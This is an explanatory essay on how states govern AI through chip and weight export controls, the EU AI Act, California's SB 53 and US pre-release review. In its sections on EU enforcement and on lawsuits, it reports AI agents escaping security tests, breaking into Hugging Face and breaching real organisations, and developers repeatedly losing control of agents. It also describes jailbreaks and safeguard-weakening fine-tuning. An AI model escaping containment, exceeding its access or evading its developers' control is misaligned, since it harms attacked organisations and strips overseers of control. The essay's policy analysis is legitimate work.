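# How states try to control AI: laws, bans, export controls, kill switches and nationalisation, and what each has achieved

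## What a state can control in AI, and with what

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Governments have tried to control such models with most of the tools they use on other technologies. They pass laws, license exports, refuse to buy from certain suppliers and buy shares, and in the extreme case they can take over a company. Which tool works depends largely on its target. Training and running a model takes buildings full of costly chips, but the model itself is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

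Governments try to control AI for several reasons. One is misuse, since a criminal group or a hostile state could use a capable model to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Another is loss of control, in which a model pursues goals nobody intended and does damage before its operators can stop it. States, above all the United States and China, also want AI for themselves and fear their rivals having it. Finally, AI may destroy jobs and concentrate wealth. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) connects these last two worries with the growing interest in public shareholdings.

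In practice, the motives are often mixed. When China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI models in October 2026, its spokesperson talked of preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) pointed out that the proposal covered industries in which China has a growing advantage.

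### From the chip factory to the user

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States design most of them, and Huawei designs its own in China. The American designers rely on contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025. A government with authority over one of these firms has few products and customers to watch, and it can stop a shipment at the border.

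The finished chips go into data centres, where the owner and the user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. A state can therefore restrict a developer by legally requiring cloud companies to stop serving it.

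Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need permits, power lines and cooling plant. OpenAI's computing fleet had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) cautions that somebody could build a data centre underground, and that a satellite image does not show which computations run inside one. A government needs reports from the owner to learn that.

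The next step is training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the chips, and the process adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until its output improves. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models of their time frontier models. That description is too vague for a law, so several laws use the amount of computation in training instead. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made US developers report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. No publicly known model had reached that figure when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The test is rough because refinements after the main training run use far less compute and can still change what a model does, and because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations.

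A state also has the most physical control over AI during training, because training needs a very large cluster of chips, one company directs it, and nobody outside the company has a copy of the model yet. But the state usually knows little about what is being trained. Before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of a new model when the developer announced it publicly.

Training a model produces its weights, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The provider can refuse requests, close an account or withdraw the model, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do any of these. In June 2026 a United States order against Anthropic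 led to temporary shutdowns worldwide, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, but with API access the provider can repair the safeguard for everyone once it learns of the jailbreak.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, which makes the model open-weight. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did so in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models of the time on Moonshot's own tests. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them released in a compressed format that uses four bits each. The file is about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Once someone has downloaded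 it, the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account, and a modest amount of further training can weaken the safeguards that the developer built in.

The last stage a state can control is the use of a model by people and organisations. It can forbid a use and punish offenders within its jurisdiction. A regulator can easily find a hospital or bank that relies on AI, but someone running a downloaded model on a private server is harder to find, because running a single copy takes far less compute than training. A single use can also cause widespread harm, for example if a model produces a design for a dangerous pathogen. Sastry and colleagues conclude from this that rules on deployment are not enough, and that governments also need some control over development.

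### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues base their case for controlling AI through compute on four properties: governments can detect large clusters of chips, the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, anyone with the specifications can work out how much computing a given number of chips provides, and very few companies make the best ones. Chips and model weights differ most in the second property. A chip that is busy with one firm's job is unavailable to others, and whoever possesses it can unplug it. Weights are a file, which can be copied at almost no cost, and each copy works as well as the original. The United States faced the same problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, a method for sending secret messages.

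Chips are easy to count mainly for somebody who can see the seller's books. Outside estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals. A government that can demand sales records will get a better count of lawfully traded chips, but not a much better count of smuggled ones.

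The number of copies hardly matters with open weights, because one surviving copy is enough. According to the newsletter Technically, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by March 2026 from Hugging Face, the best-known public repository. A government could order the developer and the repository to take the files down, but it could not delete them from the machines of people who already had them, many of whom live in other countries. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* also concludes that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect. Closed weights avoid this problem only while they stay secret, because a thief who steals them can do everything a downloader can.

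Even then, the need for compute limits who can run a model. K3 needs a server with about eight of Nvidia's largest chips, so casual users cannot run it on a home computer. A company, a foreign ministry or a criminal group can run it if it has the money to rent such a server, and smaller open models need much less computing power.

### Where the levers lie

The United States has the most scope for control because its companies design the leading chips, own most of the data centres and run the best-known laboratories. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

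Taiwan's role is manufacturing. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer, according to Sastry and colleagues, and it still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists 2-nanometre production as ramping up in Hsinchu, while the Arizona plants meant for the same generation are under construction. American dependence on Taiwan is shrinking slowly. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in volume in Arizona since late 2024, and once it finishes everything it has announced there, Arizona will have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

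The Dutch government exerts control through ASML, whose exports it has restricted since 2023. The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* (2026) describes the policy as widely seen as part of an American effort to limit China's access. The restrictions apply to the more advanced machines, and a large trade with China continues. In 2025, 33% of ASML's machines by number went to China, down from 41% the year before. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers use them for older processes.

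China's oldest means of control is its supply of raw materials. It mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Beijing put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened them that October, then suspended the newer controls as part of a trade truce with Washington. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. A separate ban on sending gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, to the United States is on hold until 27 January, though VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the general licensing rules still apply. Short extensions let Beijing keep the threat of renewed restrictions while the two governments negotiate.

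China's newer source of leverage is its AI models. Transpacifica estimates that Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would require a licence to export the weights of its strongest models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the thresholds, which include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (weights) and a global top-ten rank in certain capabilities.

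Under the draft, foreign customers could go on using a restricted model through an API, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, an acknowledgement that it can't be recalled, and new open releases might qualify for automatic approval. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December, although exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of models, which seems right. If it did, users elsewhere would keep the models they have but get no newer ones.

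Most other governments have none of these means of control. They can regulate services and uses on their own territory, and foreign companies have more reason to follow these rules when the market is large, but they cannot withhold the chips or halt a training run in another country.

### The instruments, and five questions to ask of them

Some instruments act on a thing, such as a chip or a service, and others on the company behind it.

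| Instrument | What the government does | Stage it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in law | Requires developers or providers to test, report or disclose | Training, service, use |
| Approval before release | Examines a model before the public can have it | Between training and release |
| Bans | Forbids a product, a use or a kind of development | Mostly service and use; in some proposals, training |
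| Export controls | Requires a licence to send something to certain places or people | Chips, chipmaking machines, weights, sometimes API access |
| Shutdown powers | Orders someone to switch off a model or a chip | Data centre, service |
| Blacklisting and compulsion | Shuts a company out of government business, or orders it to supply | The company |
| Shareholdings | Buys or receives a minority stake | The company |
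| Takeover | Takes ownership or full control | The company, with its weights, chips and contracts |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun, because it starts with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and export controls. That fairly describes a trend, but taking over a laboratory lets a government tell it what to train, which a small non-voting stake does not.

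Five questions allow a comparison between instruments as unlike as a reporting duty and a seizure.

1. Does the government have the legal power? Officials in a hurry often reach for a statute that legislators wrote with something else in mind, and a court may disagree with their reading.
2. What does the measure reach? An order to close an API does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, and a ban on selling chips leaves the buyer with those it bought last year.
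3. How fast does it work? A provider can close an account in minutes. Withholding lithography machines may take years to show in a country's output of chips.
4. What does it damage besides its target? Critics of the American chip controls, whose objections Sastry and colleagues collect, point to lost sales for American and allied firms and to the stronger incentive for China to build an industry of its own.
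5. Can the government undo it? Beijing has suspended its mineral controls and can bring them back on a date of its choosing. A government that permits the release of a model's weights and later regrets it has no such option.

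## Laws that put duties on AI developers

A legislature can pass a law that gives AI developers duties, and have a regulator penalise those that fall short, without owning their companies or blocking their products. The recent laws on frontier models mostly follow one design. A threshold, usually an amount of training compute, determines which developers the law covers. Those developers must test their models, report serious incidents and write down how they manage the gravest risks. Most of the laws also protect employees who warn the authorities. The regulator can demand documents and seek fines, but the model normally stays on the market in the meantime.

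*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It found that under all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. Legislators disagree much more about which models and which harms to cover.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

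The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. One part regulates AI systems according to their use, and another regulates the general-purpose models on which companies build those systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

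Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model above this line has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also decide to put a smaller model in this class. The provider of any model in the class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

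The Act leaves the details of these duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Under the code, for example, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

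The Act is less clear on whether a provider must let outsiders test its model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in November that the Act requires external experts to test very capable models. CSIS reads the Act as permitting internal evaluation and finds the requirement for outside testing only in the code. The code waives that requirement if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. A company that refused outside testing could therefore argue in court that the Act does not require it.

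If the Commission suspects a breach, it can start by requesting documents. If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or the source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the provider fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may negotiate with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding.

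A provider that refuses such a request can be fined. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

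### What Brussels has postponed and what it has enforced

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

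The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Providers have had to follow them since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers since 2 August 2026. Since then, companies have also had to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes. Companies with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to those systems' output.

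The Commission gained its new powers just after the sort of incident they were meant for. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, the public model repository. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although a panel of 60 outside scientists supports it.

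The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 other companies had to explain why they lacked the summaries of training data that the law had required for a year.

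In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits what a legal duty to report incidents can achieve, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

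By early December the Commission had only requested information. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The companies could claim the Act's research exemptions, since the escapes happened during testing. The sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The Commission also has to consider the reaction of President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

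### California's SB 53

California is home to many of the leading developers, so its law matters well beyond the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, including that of their affiliates.

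A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, but it faces a civil penalty if it breaks the published framework. Such commitments used to be voluntary. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see.

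The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
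- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably fell outside most of this definition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold for reporting for this reason.

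Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's revenue test, and trivial for the biggest developers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Virkkunen's remarks a year later suggest that the problem exists outside California too.

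Tips may also be scarce because the special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, so an engineer on another team who saw something alarming would have to work out which law applied before speaking up.

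It is too early to tell how many incidents SB 53 has revealed, because developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, defends it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The report also calls on California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

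### Auditors, and the laws in other places

Newsom signed two laws in 2026 meant to create a profession of outside AI checkers. AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 concerns standards for independent organisations that verify AI systems. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or verifier. The laws may still be useful, because a later audit requirement would mean little if anyone could call themselves an auditor.

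A bigger difficulty is who pays the auditors. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the labs. In November an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended that California license auditors and consider having state officials assign them to companies, CalMatters reported. The panel also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and emergency shutdown measures that go beyond anything in SB 53.

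New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators removed its whistleblower protections before the final version. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which keeps California's reporting deadlines. It also requires large developers to submit to an independent audit (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), a requirement that neither California nor New York managed to pass.

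South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is broader and more lenient. Its safety duties apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it also requires labels on AI-generated content and extra care in "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

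| Law | Threshold for the main safety duties | Deadline for serious incidents | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | In the voluntary code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | $1 million per violation |

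### Washington's position

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to overturn one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws the administration considers cumbersome.

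Supporters of this approach want to spare companies from complying with a different law in each state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing while telling states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). So far state laws vary less than critics feared, at least for frontier models, because the three states copied so much from one another. OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach as "reverse federalism", in which state laws become the national standard. SB 53 also lets developers report incidents under a federal rule instead, if California finds that rule at least as strict, though no such rule exists yet.

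Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released.

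For now the administration relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord took far less time to negotiate than a statute usually takes to pass, and it goes further than SB 53 on audits. But because it is voluntary, a company can miss a deadline without breaking the law.

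### Older laws in new cases

Governments can also pursue AI developers under laws that are not specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long been able to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Its power over deceptive practices could also give voluntary promises some legal force, since a company may have misled customers if it told them it followed a safety practice and did not.

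California made a similar argument when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has cooperated with Bonta's office.

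Bonta's claims rest on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that interferes with the community's rights. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models and of disrupting local organisations and services. California wants the court to order safer testing and make the company pay. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident and its low penalties may explain why the state turned to these older laws.

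General laws are already in force and cover conduct no legislator foresaw, but what they require is uncertain. The law of nuisance does not specify how secure a test environment must be, so OpenAI could not have looked it up beforehand, and the San Francisco court will now have to consider the question after the damage.

### The case for statutes and the case against

A statute written for AI should reduce that uncertainty, because a developer can read in advance what it must do and go to court if the regulator gets the law wrong. Under the EU's rules on fines, for example, the Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so these protections are untested.

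Clear rules don't guarantee compliance either. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of training data nor joined informal talks with it. Publishing the summaries is one of the simplest duties in the Act, and the companies had had a year to do it. Many providers seem to have waited until the Commission could punish them.

Critics also object that legislation is slow, and the EU's record supports them. Two years passed between the adoption of the AI Act and the first day the Commission could fine a model provider, and the Hugging Face attack came just before that day. Enforcement may also be slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft procedure would give the Commission five years to impose a fine and restart that period at each of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years.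 That may suit a copyright dispute, but a model can be obsolete within months. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that legislators should start with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules would go out of date faster. SB 53 supports this only in part. Its framework requirement can adapt as companies revise their practices, but its definition of an incident proved too narrow within its first year.

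Thresholds also go out of date. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The EU can respond by designating a smaller model or by changing the threshold without a new act of parliament, and the Commission is now reviewing its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute, so they cannot always tell which developers the law covers.

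The cost to small firms depends on how legislators draft the law. SB 53's revenue test exempts small firms from most duties, and its civil penalties apply only to large developers. The EU's fines for model providers have no such cut-off. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its annual sales, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. But under California's law, a small company could train a dangerous model and face few duties. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that small companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

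## Government review before a model is released

Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer can put a model on the market and answer to the regulator afterwards. A review before release lets officials examine the model while the developer still holds the only copy. In the mildest version, officials test the model and share their findings, and the developer decides what to do. In the strictest, the developer can't release the model until officials grant a licence. Review in the United States is voluntary but has sometimes worked like a licence, while review in China is compulsory.

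### Testing by agreement

The American system began with agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, which lets testers measure what the model can do, not just how often it refuses. CAISI can also keep assessing the model after release.

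TRAINS, a task force from several agencies, runs the tests. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. When the government announced the task force, it did not explain what it would do about a model that did badly.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Mythos and other increasingly powerful models prompted the White House to prepare an order on reviews before release, and an early draft would have made the reviews compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)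 reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers the review. Clause (a) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

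The order sets no public numerical threshold like the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, so a developer can't work out whether the order covers its model, but clause (b) lets it ask the government. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that officials could widen or narrow the scope of the review without telling the public. Secrecy is useful, though, because a published test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for and attackers what the government worries about. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify for being unusually good at designing pathogens.

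Clause (b) also lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The government helps choose the partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last. This stage is meant to give operators of critical infrastructure time to repair their systems before attackers get the same model.

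Clause (c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, but it gives companies limited protection. Section 5 preserves any power a department already has under another law and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

The order does not allow officials to refuse a release, and it does not require developers to fix the problems officials find. Its only rule for the period after release is an instruction in section 4 that prosecutors prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

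### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, according to the White House, and officials briefed leading companies on it on 4 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The administration said it had no plans to publish the text, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

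The public knows about the framework only from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from various parts of the administration share the review and want models that are nearly ready to launch. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with a log of everyone who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.

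Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall the copies of an open model, so reviewing it before release would matter more than it does for a closed one. But many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to hand them to the NSA. Nolan reports an argument that the exclusion could hurt companies that make open models by pushing customers towards closed models with government approval.

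### GPT-5.6 and what followed

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through government review before the framework existed. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6.

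OpenAI expected it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its executives said that they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but that they could not explain how the White House made its choices (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

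CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios's *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

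Legally, the official was probably right, but in practice OpenAI had postponed a launch at the government's request, let officials vet its customers and waited for the tests to finish. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the two cases together established government approval as a practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* had predicted something similar, because a company that declines a review risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from the security agencies.

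The review may also have improved the product. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Neither side has listed the changes, so outsiders can't judge how much safer they made the model.

On 4 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration about its handling of both companies. They asked which officials decide on releases and what legal authority they intend to use (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

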